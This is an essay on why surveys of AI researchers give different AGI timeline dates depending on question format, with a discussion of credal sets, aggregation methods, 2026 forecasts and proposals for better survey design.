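Some people misunderstand fixed-probabilities questions. Zhu and colleagues asked for values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. These values should rise from the first box to the last, but some participants entered them in reverse order, and others entered values that rose and then fell, like a bell curve. Errors and signs of confusion were more common in this format than when people gave probabilities for fixed ranges.

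A survey team can spot answers in the wrong order, but it can't detect some other misreadings. A researcher asked how many years until they "expect" a 50% probability of HLMI might give the single date they find most likely. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, that date usually comes before the median, as it did for the hypothetical respondent whose mode was 2 years away and whose median was 10. This misreading would make 50% dates earlier only in the format that asks for years, which matches the direction of the gap. But it wouldn't explain the gap at 10%, where the HLMI formats also differ by a factor of two.

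People could also misread the fixed-years question. Asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, Ben might give the chance that HLMI arrives between now and year 10, between years 10 and 20, and between years 20 and 40. He would then answer 25%, 19% and 25%. A team that treated these answers as cumulative would place his 50% date far too late, because the last two are much too low. This misreading can't be very common, because it often produces answers that don't rise from one date to the next, whereas the median answers for HLMI rise steadily.

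Survey teams can make the same kind of mistake when they report answers. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Bouchard objected that someone would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of panelists would choose a scenario. The institute changed the wording in its report in December 2025.

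The respondents on that panel may have been as confused as the readers. If some of them gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted the result of a vote, the average of their answers doesn't measure either. A small share of people answering a different question can also move the average in a timeline survey, even if the rest understand the question.

### An arbitrary point inside the set

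The person who replied to the credal-set comment expected to answer from the interior of their set, not from its edges. They suggested that a respondent arrives at such an answer by making up weights on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question and the respondent's mood.

A gap between large groups arises only if the wording pushes most people the same way. If mood were the only influence, half the researchers in each group would lean towards their faster candidates and half towards their slower ones, and the two formats would agree. Suppose Lena puts 75% of the weight on her 17-year candidate when a survey asks for dates, and 25% when it asks for probabilities. She would give 20 years as her 50% date, but her probabilities would be 22%, 39% and 62%, which fit a curve that reaches 50% after 28 years. Her dates would be about 30% closer in the fixed-probabilities format, roughly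 the difference that Grace and colleagues estimated for 2016.

The weights could also change from one line of the questionnaire to the next. Lena's fast candidate gives HLMI a 33.5% chance within 10 years, and her slow candidate gives it the same chance within 20. If she used the fast candidate for the 10-year line and the slow one for the 20-year line, she would enter 33.5% both times, and a survey team might conclude that she saw no chance of HLMI arriving between years 10 and 20.

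This account describes what it might be like to answer such a question better than the fixed-edge explanation does, but it predicts very little. It allows a gap of any size in either direction unless someone explains why asking for a date should favour fast candidates. Anchoring and spreading could explain this, but then most of the predictions would come from them.

### What each explanation predicts

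The explanations' predictions differ more for some observations than for others. The last column of the table gives the sum of two answers from the same person, the probability that HLMI arrives by 2040 and the probability that it does not.

| Explanation | Format with earlier dates | Gap grows with uncertainty | Neighbouring questions matter | "By 2040" plus "not by 2040" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
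| Lowest number in a credal set | Fixed probabilities | Yes | No | Below 100% |
| Few remembered cases | Fixed years below 50%, fixed probabilities above | Yes | No | 100% on average |
| Spreading answers over a list | Depends on the list | Probably | Yes | Could be anything |
| Stopping too soon after zero | Fixed probabilities | Probably | Perhaps | Below 100% |
| Rounding | Neither | Slightly | No | Close to 100% |
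| 50% for "don't know" | Fixed years below 50%, fixed probabilities above | Yes | Not much | 100% |
| Percentage scale | No prediction near 50% | Mainly for rare events | Examples do | About 100% |
| Misreading | Depends on the mistake | No | Perhaps | Depends on the mistake |
| Arbitrary point in a credal set | Depends on the wording | Yes | Yes | Could be anything |

The direction of the gap is the best-established fact about it, but it does little to show which explanation is right. Two of the explanations predict that direction for HLMI, and three more can produce it with a suitable list, wording or mistake. Respondents' uncertainty is even less useful for choosing between them, since nearly every explanation implies that the format has more influence on people who are unsure. Most of the explanations, including the credal-set proposal, have difficulty accounting for the small gap for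 FAOL in 2023.

Neighbouring questions are more informative. Grace's observation about the 10% date is evidence against fixed edges, and against small samples or rounding being the full explanation. It is consistent with spreading and with people making up weights as they go. The laundry answers support the same conclusions. Both pieces of evidence are weak, but they are independent.

The last column would separate the explanations better than anything the surveys have measured. It would not separate Lena's credal set from Ben's habit of stopping early, since their totals for HLMI within 40 years would be similar, at 75% and 70%. Separating those two would take a question about something with known odds, such as a spinner. Ben should still stop early on such a question, while Lena would have only one distribution to report.

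Several of these mechanisms could easily be at work in the same person. A researcher might have a credal set, lean towards one part of it because of the dates on the page, and round the result. Small samples and fifty-fifty answers would both widen the gap at 90% and narrow it at 10%, so they could explain why the narrower tasks differ from HLMI, provided that something else lowers the HLMI probabilities across the whole range. A single answer can't lie both at a fixed edge of the set and at an arbitrary point inside it. Different respondents might still give different kinds of answer, and because each person saw only one format, the survey results would mix the two kinds together.

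## Combining the answers and choosing what to report

Survey teams have to combine thousands of answers into a publishable result, even if no one has explained the gap between question formats. In 2023, Grace and colleagues reduced about 5,000 numbers on HLMI to one headline year, 2047. That year depends on how they fitted a curve to each person's answers, how they averaged the curves, and how many people they assigned to each format.

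### From three answers to one year

Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability, and the team fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three. Gamma distributions are smooth curves for quantities that can't be negative, and two numbers determine their shape. A curve can pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three, so the team chose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors in probability.

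The pooled curve averages the probabilities from all the fitted curves at each future date, combining respondents from both formats. It reached 50% after 24 years.

To see roughly how the two formats produced that figure, we can use Lena's candidate distributions, which reach 50% after 17 and 34 years, as stand-ins for the formats' pooled curves. The average of the two reaches 50% after 23.6 years, when the faster curve is at 62% and the slower one is at 38%. So neither format's answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

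The result also depends on how many people answer each format, even if their opinions stay the same. Grace and colleagues split respondents evenly. If they had given 80% of respondents the fixed-probabilities questions, the same calculation would put the pooled 50% date about 19 years away, in 2042. If they had given 80% the other format, it would be about 29 years away, in 2052.

If the credal-set proposal is right, people who gave dates were answering from their upper curves and people who gave probabilities were answering from their lower ones. The 2047 figure then comes from a mixture that respondents might not hold. Every one of them might be like Lena, with no idea how to weight the candidates, and the equal weights would come from the random assignment. The year 2047 would still lie between the edges, so it wouldn't be wrong, but it would be more precise than anything the respondents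 expressed.

A better headline would be that the 50% date was 2040 when researchers gave dates and 2057 when they gave probabilities. Readers can use this headline without accepting the credal-set proposal, because it only includes the date that each group's answers implied. If one format turns out to be more accurate, they can use the date from that format.

"2040 to 2057" needs a label saying that it is a range of 50% dates, because readers could mistake it for a range in which HLMI will probably arrive. Under Lena's candidates, HLMI has only a 21% or 25% chance of arriving between those years. The range also describes averages of large groups, so individual researchers' 50% dates could fall outside it.

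### What changes when someone else does the averaging

Adamczewski went back to the 2023 answers and varied each step to see which choices mattered.

Some of the gamma curves fitted the answers very badly, but this had little effect on the pooled curve. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds 777 times higher. Minimizing squared error allows this because it treats a difference of a few percentage points near 100% as no worse than the same difference near 50%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through each respondent's three points, the pooled curve barely changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small, but most of the original fits were acceptable.

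On the credal-set reading, a person's three answers may come from different candidate distributions. A curve that passes through all three answers would then reproduce them without recovering any distribution the person holds, so an exact fit is less of an advantage than it seems.

A survey team can report the raw answers to one question in one format without fitting curves. It needs curves to combine formats or to compare surveys from different years, because "within 20 years" ends on a different date in each survey.

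The method of averaging matters more. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% and 100% for a certain year. The mean is 30% and the median is 0%. Many of the 2023 answers followed this pattern for early dates, with most people near zero and a minority much higher, so the median curve starts below the mean curve. At late dates, most people are near 100% and a minority pull the mean down, so the median curve ends above it. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the same people look more confident.

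The split was most extreme for FAOL, where the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. A mean of around 50% would describe very few of those researchers, and a median could jump from one cluster to the other if a few people changed their answers.

Taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had not proved it. It is true because a person's curve has reached p by year t exactly when their date for p is no later than t. For example, if most people's curves have reached 50% by 2060, most people's 50% dates are 2060 or earlier, and vice versa. With an even number of people, the two curves can differ slightly, depending on how the team chooses a median from the two middle values.

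Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme answers more weight. If two people answer 10% and 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and changing the 1% to 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method fails when people answer exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, and found that the ordinary mean was roughly equivalent to the geometric mean of odds with answers limited to between 10% and 90%. That limit is severe for a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

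He chose the median for his own summary but has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. He also combined HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, on the grounds that both describe machines that can do all human work.

| What the curve combines | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

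(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL.) The last column shows how much the averaging method matters. Adding the FAOL answers moves the 80% date seven years earlier, even though they are much later than the HLMI answers, because the median curve is much steeper.

Adamczewski combined the two events because he thinks readers will remember one headline whatever the survey team does. He checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Writers seem to pick the earlier event, but combining the two creates the same problem as combining formats, because the analyst chooses the equal weights and a researcher who gave 2047 for one event might reject 2073 as a combined date for both.

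He is most confident about a different change, showing how widely the respondents' curves differ. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole graph. Readers who see only the pooled curve and its narrow band of sampling error can easily miss this spread.

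Some of that spread comes from the questions, since some respondents gave dates and others probabilities, and some answered about tasks and others about occupations. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call the result unstable opinion rather than disagreement. Separate bands for the date and probability formats would help readers tell unstable opinion from disagreement.

If there is room for only one sentence, he recommends giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is much better than giving only a 50% date, because it shows how uncertain the pooled forecast is. The range "2040 to 2057" instead shows how much the 50% date depends on the question, so a careful summary of HLMI would give both kinds of range.

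### Which comparisons still hold

Some findings from these surveys hold whichever edge of a credal set people report. The most useful is that the 50% date for HLMI came closer by the same amount in both formats between 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues tested the change using only people who were given the fixed-probabilities format, so a difference between formats can't have caused it. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers, and found a significant shift for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052). They also note that even the longer of the two 2023 results for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

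Under the credal-set proposal, respondents who gave dates in 2022 were naming the earliest dates their candidates allowed. If people in 2023 had held the same candidates and only changed how they chose among them, their dates would have moved later. The 2023 dates were earlier, which suggests that the candidates themselves changed. The argument is weaker for people who gave probabilities, because they could have raised their answers just by moving away from the lowest probabilities their candidates allowed.

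The order of events is also the same in both formats, with respondents putting HLMI well before FAOL whether they named dates or probabilities. The direction of differences between groups, such as those who studied in Asia and those who studied in North America, should also hold as long as each group has about the same mix of formats. The size of the difference is less certain, since it averages the difference between the groups' upper curves and the difference between their lower ones.

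Conclusions about the shape of the pooled curve are much less reliable. Its 10% date of 2027 and 50% date of 2047 don't show that a typical researcher's own 10% and 50% dates were 20 years apart. Part of the curve's width comes from disagreement among researchers, and part from averaging two question formats that give different dates across the whole curve. For the same reasons, subtracting the pooled probability for 2040 from the one for 2050 may give an estimate for that decade that no researcher held.

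### Forecasts from 2026

Many newer forecasts give much earlier dates, but they need the same checks. They are hard to compare without knowing which event each one is about, any conditions attached to it, and whether a range describes one person's uncertainty or disagreement among several people.

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | AI can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | Median 50% date 2033 |
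| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median probability 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | AI can replace an AGI company's whole coding staff | 10%, 50% and 90% dates: mid-2027, mid-2032, 2085 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10%, 50% and 90% dates: 2027, 2030, after 2050 |
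| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | The same coding milestone as Lifland's, if progress is as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

The summit survey asked respondents for the year in which they saw a 50% chance that "we will have developed AGI". Like the HLMI question, it asked about feasibility, not adoption, but its threshold was 90% of roles instead of every task. An optional question asked for the 25% date, and the median of the 48 answers was 2030.

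Because all of these people named dates, 2033 is the median of their earliest acceptable 50% dates on the credal-set reading. A fixed-years question might have produced a later date. Applying the twofold gap found in 2023 would double seven years to 14 and give 2040, but nobody knows whether people who think about timelines for a living have the same gap. Many of them may have settled on one curve long ago.

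The organisers also reported that 73% of respondents "assigned" at least a 50% chance to AGI by 2035. They inferred this from the dates respondents gave, as the survey didn't ask for that probability. The inference is valid for a person with a single curve, but for someone like Lena, it only shows that one of her candidate curves reaches 50% by 2035.

The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2031 to 2036. The respondents' dates were close together, but that doesn't mean any of them was confident AGI would arrive in those years. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 is also less likely to work on its risks, and therefore less likely to attend the summit. So the gap between this survey's 2033 and the 2023 survey's 2047 doesn't measure how much researchers changed their minds.

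The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they expected this if it happened. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote to the same results instead describes a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

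The panel's median year, 2050, is easy to mistake for a 50% date. It assumes that the event happens, and the median probability of that was 80%. For someone who gave the median answer to every part, the cumulative probabilities would be:

| Year | If the event happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person's 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those points would put it in about 2057. The question is also about agreement among panelists, who might take several years to accept that AGI exists. Comparing 2050 with the summit's 2033 would therefore mix different people, events and conditions.

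Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Unlike the ranges above, each of theirs describes one person's uncertainty. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's 50% date for full automation of coding is five years after his 10% date but more than 50 years before his 90% date. Quoting only the 50% date leaves out this long tail.

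These forecasts should have no format gap, because Lifland and Halstead each start with a complete curve from a computer model and adjust it, so they can check that their dates and probabilities agree. Lifland describes his adjustments as changes to dates. Halstead describes his as changes to probabilities, since he thought the model's 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035 were too confident. Respondents to the researcher surveys only entered numbers, with no curve to check them against.

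Journalists have confused different kinds of AGI forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several newspapers that compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with a new date that wasn't a most likely year. Some used the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which may differ from the median of the model's results. Several also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's numbers. Kokotajlo's 50% date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and measuring from 2027 instead made the delay look about a year longer.

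The forecasts then moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's 50% date for the coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. It describes this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. It had been unclear about whether its earlier forecasts allowed for government action to slow progress.

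In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. This milestone is harder than automating coding, which Lifland had given a 50% chance of happening by mid-2032 less than a year before. His forecast must have moved at least four years earlier, though the new assumption may account for some of the change.

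A spring survey can therefore be out of date by winter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. This is a reason to suspect the later dates in the table are too late. But these forecasts were about near-term progress, and underestimating that doesn't show how wrong someone is about AGI.

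### One curve or a set of curves

Forecasters disagree about whether to publish a single best-guess curve. The AI Futures Project thinks a numerical model makes a forecast's reasoning easier to inspect, since anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see the result. The group gives little weight to the researcher surveys, partly because it takes the format gap as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about AGI forecasting. That may be true, but on the credal-set reading, someone who had thought about it for years could produce the same gap.

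Supporters of a single curve also argue that someone has to choose one. A government either funds a programme or doesn't, and its decision amounts to a bet on when AGI will arrive. If the forecaster won't choose a curve, the official who reads the forecast must, probably with less knowledge.

Defenders of imprecise forecasts reply that having to choose an action doesn't show that a person has a precise belief. Someone might fund the programme because of a promise, a legal duty or its other benefits. These defenders recommend giving no more precision than the forecaster can justify. For example, someone who is sure 2060 is too late for a 50% date, but has no reason to prefer 2036 to 2040, should rule out 2060 and keep the other two.

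If forecasters give rough weights so that their candidates can be averaged, the weights may be as arbitrary as the single date they replace. Lena might say 50:50 if pressed, and this might be a better guess than 90:10, but "I don't know" may describe her belief at least as well. Someone who thought the two candidates exactly equally plausible would come to prefer one after any small piece of evidence in its favour, whereas someone who can't weigh them might still have no preference.

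To give an imprecise forecast, Lena would have to choose where her range starts and ends, and 17 and 34 years are hardly easier to justify than 24. Defenders of imprecise forecasts accept that the endpoints are vague but consider a rough range less arbitrary than a single number inside it.

Forecasters also need to say how much of their doubt the numbers include. Lifland's model gave a 50% date of late 2030 for the coding milestone. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data, and he moved the 90% date from 2062 to 2085. One reader might take the model's original dates literally while another adds ten years to be cautious. If the cautious reader also adds years to the adjusted dates, they may allow for the same doubt twice. Publishing a set of curves doesn't remove this problem, because readers can still wonder whether the set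 is complete.

### The case for leading with the 10% date

Some campaigners for a pause in AGI development want reports to lead with the 10% date. They argue that if AGI could kill everyone, safeguards must be in place by the time its arrival becomes a serious possibility, because waiting until the 50% date would leave an even chance of being too late.

One campaigner applied this in early 2026 to a combined forecast from several prediction sites. Its 80% range began in 2027, which left about a 10% chance that AGI would arrive before then, so the campaigner called for an immediate global treaty. A critic objected that some of the underlying questions only required a system to pass a few tests, including exam questions and an old video game, which it could do without being dangerous. The campaigner replied that one system able to pass them all would be general enough to automate AI research,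 and that much more capable systems would soon follow. The forecast's 10% date is a sensible deadline only if a system that passes the tests is likely to lead soon to much more capable ones.

The argument for using the 10% date in planning is strong, but surveys measure that date badly. The median 2023 answers give 2028 in one format and 2033 in the other. When a gamma curve fits only two of a person's three points, the one it misses is always the 10% or the 90% point. The pooled figure of 10% by 2027 also mixes each researcher's uncertainty with disagreement among researchers.

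None of this is a reason to wait for better data. Someone who wants to be ready before any acceptable distribution reaches 10% should use the upper curve, which for Lena means preparing within 2.6 years instead of 5.2. Anyone who leads a report with the 10% date should still give the answers from both formats and say what the event is.

### Planning for early and late arrival

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long and plan for the whole range. In his 2026 Forethought essay on broad timelines, he puts a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2038 and gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

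He uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show how little a single year conveys. The most likely year is 2028, but the probability of arrival by then is only 27%. The forecast puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them, or waiting until the experts agree, which may not happen before AGI arrives. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival. People who already work on AI risk, however, may be neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within that time is about one in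 five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He adds that work on AI risk may be more neglected now than later, which favours acting sooner.

This calculation needs a single probability, but a person may have several. Suppose that in 2023 Lena can fund one of two projects. A two-year project is worth 6 units and a 20-year programme to train researchers is worth 10, but either is worth nothing if HLMI arrives before it ends. She multiplies each value by the probability that HLMI has not arrived by the time the project ends.

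| Expected value | 17-year candidate | 34-year candidate | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year project | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 20-year programme | 4.4 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The short project is the better choice under the faster candidate, and the programme is better under the slower one. Under the credal-set proposal, an adviser would recommend the short project after asking Lena for dates but the programme after asking her for probabilities, even though her beliefs are the same in both cases.

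Equal weights narrowly favour the short project. The programme becomes the better choice once the faster candidate's weight falls below about 45%. That threshold is more useful to Lena than a 50% date, because her choice depends on whether she gives the faster candidate more or less weight than that. Treating the headline year as a prediction would be worse still. If she assumed that HLMI will arrive in 2047, the programme would finish four years before that and look worth the full 10 units.

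The choice of edge doesn't affect every decision. If she could instead fund a five-year book worth 7 units, its expected value would be 5.7 under the faster candidate and 6.3 under the slower one. The book beats the two-year project under both, so she can drop that project without choosing weights. The choice between the book and the programme would again depend on which candidate she uses.

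## Asking questions whose answers can be interpreted

Lena's adviser could have found the problem by asking her for both dates and probabilities. None of the researcher surveys asked the same person for both, which is why their results fit so many explanations. A new survey could rule out some of those explanations with a few extra questions.

### Finding out what people think the question is

Before collecting forecasts, a survey team should watch a few people answer the questionnaire aloud. Each person reads a question, says what they think it means and explains how they reach an answer. The team rewrites anything confusing and tries again with someone new, until several people in a row finish without confusion. AI Impacts tested the questions for its researcher surveys this way, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

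The format gap appeared in those surveys anyway, so careful wording probably won't remove it. But asking respondents to think aloud could help explain it. Someone who says "not in five years, not in ten, maybe in twenty" is searching upwards from the present, while someone who says "twenty years if current methods work, otherwise forty" is choosing between candidate distributions. Both might write down 20 years, so the team should record what people say.

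Such testing might have caught a problem in the report on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Bouchard pointed out that the report confused forecasts of the panel's vote on "rapid progress" with the probability of rapid progress. A footnote gave a third version of the question, the probability that panelists would choose "rapid progress."

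The three versions can have different answers even for someone with clear beliefs. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 70% of the panel will choose that description if it happens, and 15% will choose it if it doesn't. Her probability of rapid progress is 20%, but her average forecast of the panel's vote is 26% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 15%), and the vote she thinks most likely is 15%. If the institute scores forecasts by squared error, she should answer 26%. If it scores them by absolute error, she should answer 15%. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

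The institute asked about the vote because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone judges whether it happened, and the panel's vote provides a judgement. That justifies including the question, but not leaving out the simpler question of how likely panelists themselves think rapid progress is. A critic who helped persuade the institute to correct its report suggested asking both. Nobody could score the answers to the simpler question, but they are what most readers want to know.

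Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one had robots unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, and panelists could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, two panelists could choose "slow" while expecting very different rates of progress. A few think-aloud sessions would probably have revealed this.

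A later survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used a clearer question. It asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, and reminded participants to consider AI progress and disagreement among the experts. But it also showed participants the earlier panel's average forecasts of the vote, which were 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid progress. The economists' average probabilities were 39%, 47% and 14%. The two figures for moderate progress may be close by coincidence, or some economists may have based their answers on the figure they were shown. It would have been safer to show the earlier panel's forecasts after participants had answered.

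### Asking the same person both ways

Each person should answer both a fixed-years and a fixed-probabilities question, with some unrelated questions in between. The order of the two should be random, because the first answers may influence the later ones. Random order also lets the team compare its results with older surveys, since the first format each person sees reproduces the old design. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year to measure changes in opinion, and a team continuing such a series should keep the old wording for at least part of its sample.

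The survey software can then check for contradictions. If someone gives 20 years as their 50% date but a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years, the software can show them both answers and let them change the date, the probability or both. They should also be able to keep both answers if each seems defensible. Without that option, Lena would have to invent a single curve to get past the page. The team should save the original answers, because some people will revise theirs just to look consistent.

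Karger and colleagues used a similar procedure. Their participants were 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast GDP growth and other economic outcomes, both overall and under each of the three AI scenarios. The team ran seven checks on the median forecasts, including these:

- A person's overall forecast should lie between the lowest and highest of their scenario forecasts, because the scenarios cover every possibility.
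- Their forecasts of unemployment and of the shares of different kinds of job should not add up to more than 100%.
- Their forecasts should not be wildly implausible, such as GDP growth above 30% a year.
- AI progress should not push an outcome in the opposite direction from the one more than 85% of participants expected.

The team emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check, explained the problem and said they could keep any answers they had meant to give. It did not contact members of the public. It then removed forecasts that still failed the first check in the list. In the main GDP results, this left 146 of the 159 experts and superforecasters but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The experts may have made fewer mistakes to begin with, but the chance to correct them probably helped. The medians changed little. For example, the economists' median forecast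 of annual growth in the years to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

A timeline survey should use the emails, but it shouldn't delete respondents who fail the checks. Lena could fail the first check by taking her overall forecast from one candidate distribution and her scenario forecasts from the other. If a team deleted everyone like her, the remaining sample would make it seem that people have single curves. The last check also doesn't suit a timeline survey, because telling people that most others disagree with them may move them towards the majority.

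Later in the survey, each person should estimate the probability that HLMI will *not* exist in 20 years. If this estimate and their earlier probability of arrival add up to much less than 100%, they may have a credal set or a habit of giving low numbers. Some people will notice the connection and subtract their earlier answer from 100%. To avoid this, the team could ask half the sample about arrival and the other half about non-arrival, but it could then check the sum only for the group as a whole.

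People also need a way to say "never". Every date box should have an option for "never reaches this probability", and a separate question should cover the probability that HLMI never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's two-step question on AGI before 2100 also spares people from naming a date for something they don't expect. But the answers don't distinguish someone who expects AGI in 2120 from someone who thinks it is impossible.

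### Asking for a range of probabilities

The most direct way to find out whether people have a range of probabilities in mind is to let them answer with a range. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) did this in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* with questions about dementia, which they added to the 2016 round of a large national survey of older Americans. They analysed the answers of 1,255 people without a dementia diagnosis.

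Interviewers first asked people for their percent chance of developing dementia. If someone gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or whether they were rounding or approximating. People who said they were rounding could then give a more exact number, or a range if they were uncertain about the chances. People who answered "don't know" because they were unsure of the chances could also give a range.

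| What people had in mind | Share |
|---|---|
| An exact number, given at once | 35% |
| A precise number, rounded at first | 14% |
| No precise number, usually a range | 47% |
| Unclear | 4% |

The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and about a tenth of ranges were at least 80 points wide. Ranges were also common on questions other than the one about dementia. When asked about buying long-term care insurance, 42% of people had no precise number, and 46% had none when asked about moving to a nursing home. More educated people were more likely to hold ranges, which is a reason to expect them among AI researchers too.

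People's ranges seem to reflect missing information. When the interviewers asked people to imagine knowing for certain that they would develop dementia, the share with no precise probability of buying insurance fell from 42% to 17%, and when they imagined knowing that they would not, it fell to 25%. A timeline survey could likewise ask, for instance, for forecasts that assume computing power for AI keeps growing at its recent rate. If Lena's range narrowed a lot, the team would know that much of her uncertainty was about whether that growth would continue.

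An ordinary survey would have recorded a single number for nearly all of these people. That hides more than the width of their ranges:

- **The range may not contain the number.** Of the people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that did not include their first answer.
- **A round number doesn't show who is unsure.** Among people who first answered 50%, 48% turned out to have no precise number. The share was 54% among those who gave a number other than 0% or 50%, so 50% was not a special sign of not knowing.
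- **The number can hide a link with behaviour.** Among people with precise probabilities, those who thought dementia more likely also thought they were more likely to buy insurance. Among people with ranges, their first numbers showed no such link, but the upper ends of their ranges did. These estimates are rough.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari found in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* that about half the people in the same national survey rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale. Only about 5% did the opposite. If AI researchers are similar, a reported 2% chance of FAOL is probably closer to what they had in mind than a reported 30% or 50% chance of HLMI. Asking respondents whether their number is exact would help, and they could answer in seconds.

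The dementia answers are also evidence about the credal-set proposal, which says that people asked for a probability give the lowest one they find acceptable. Among people who gave a range, the average range was 16% to 46%, and the average first answer was 35%, well above the bottom of the range and above its middle. This is the closest thing to a direct test of that half of the proposal, and it counts against it. But people may forecast their own health differently from AI, and the survey can't test the other half of the proposal, which concerns dates, because it didn't ask for any.

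The ranges people gave may depend on the question's wording. The follow-up question offered the example ranges "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent", all 10 or 20 points wide. Over 60% of the people who gave ranges chose one of those widths. They may have just liked round numbers, but a new survey should leave out the examples or vary them at random.

### Objections to asking for ranges

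The ends of a range are vague, so someone who says "20% to 40%" might say "15% to 45%" next week. The team can measure how much this matters by asking some people again later. A bigger problem is that people mean different things by a range, so the team should ask for the lowest and highest probabilities they would defend. The team could check a few of these answers against the prices at which people would buy or sell a bet.

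Collecting ranges also takes effort. Karger and colleagues' survey took participants eight hours on average, and the team paid most of its experts $100 an hour. AI researchers spend about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey and would not tolerate many follow-up questions. But a team can ask the extra questions about only one event and only to a random subset of respondents. AI Impacts already shows most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents. Asking for a range directly is also quicker than the sequence of questions used for dementia, though it may encourage less thought.

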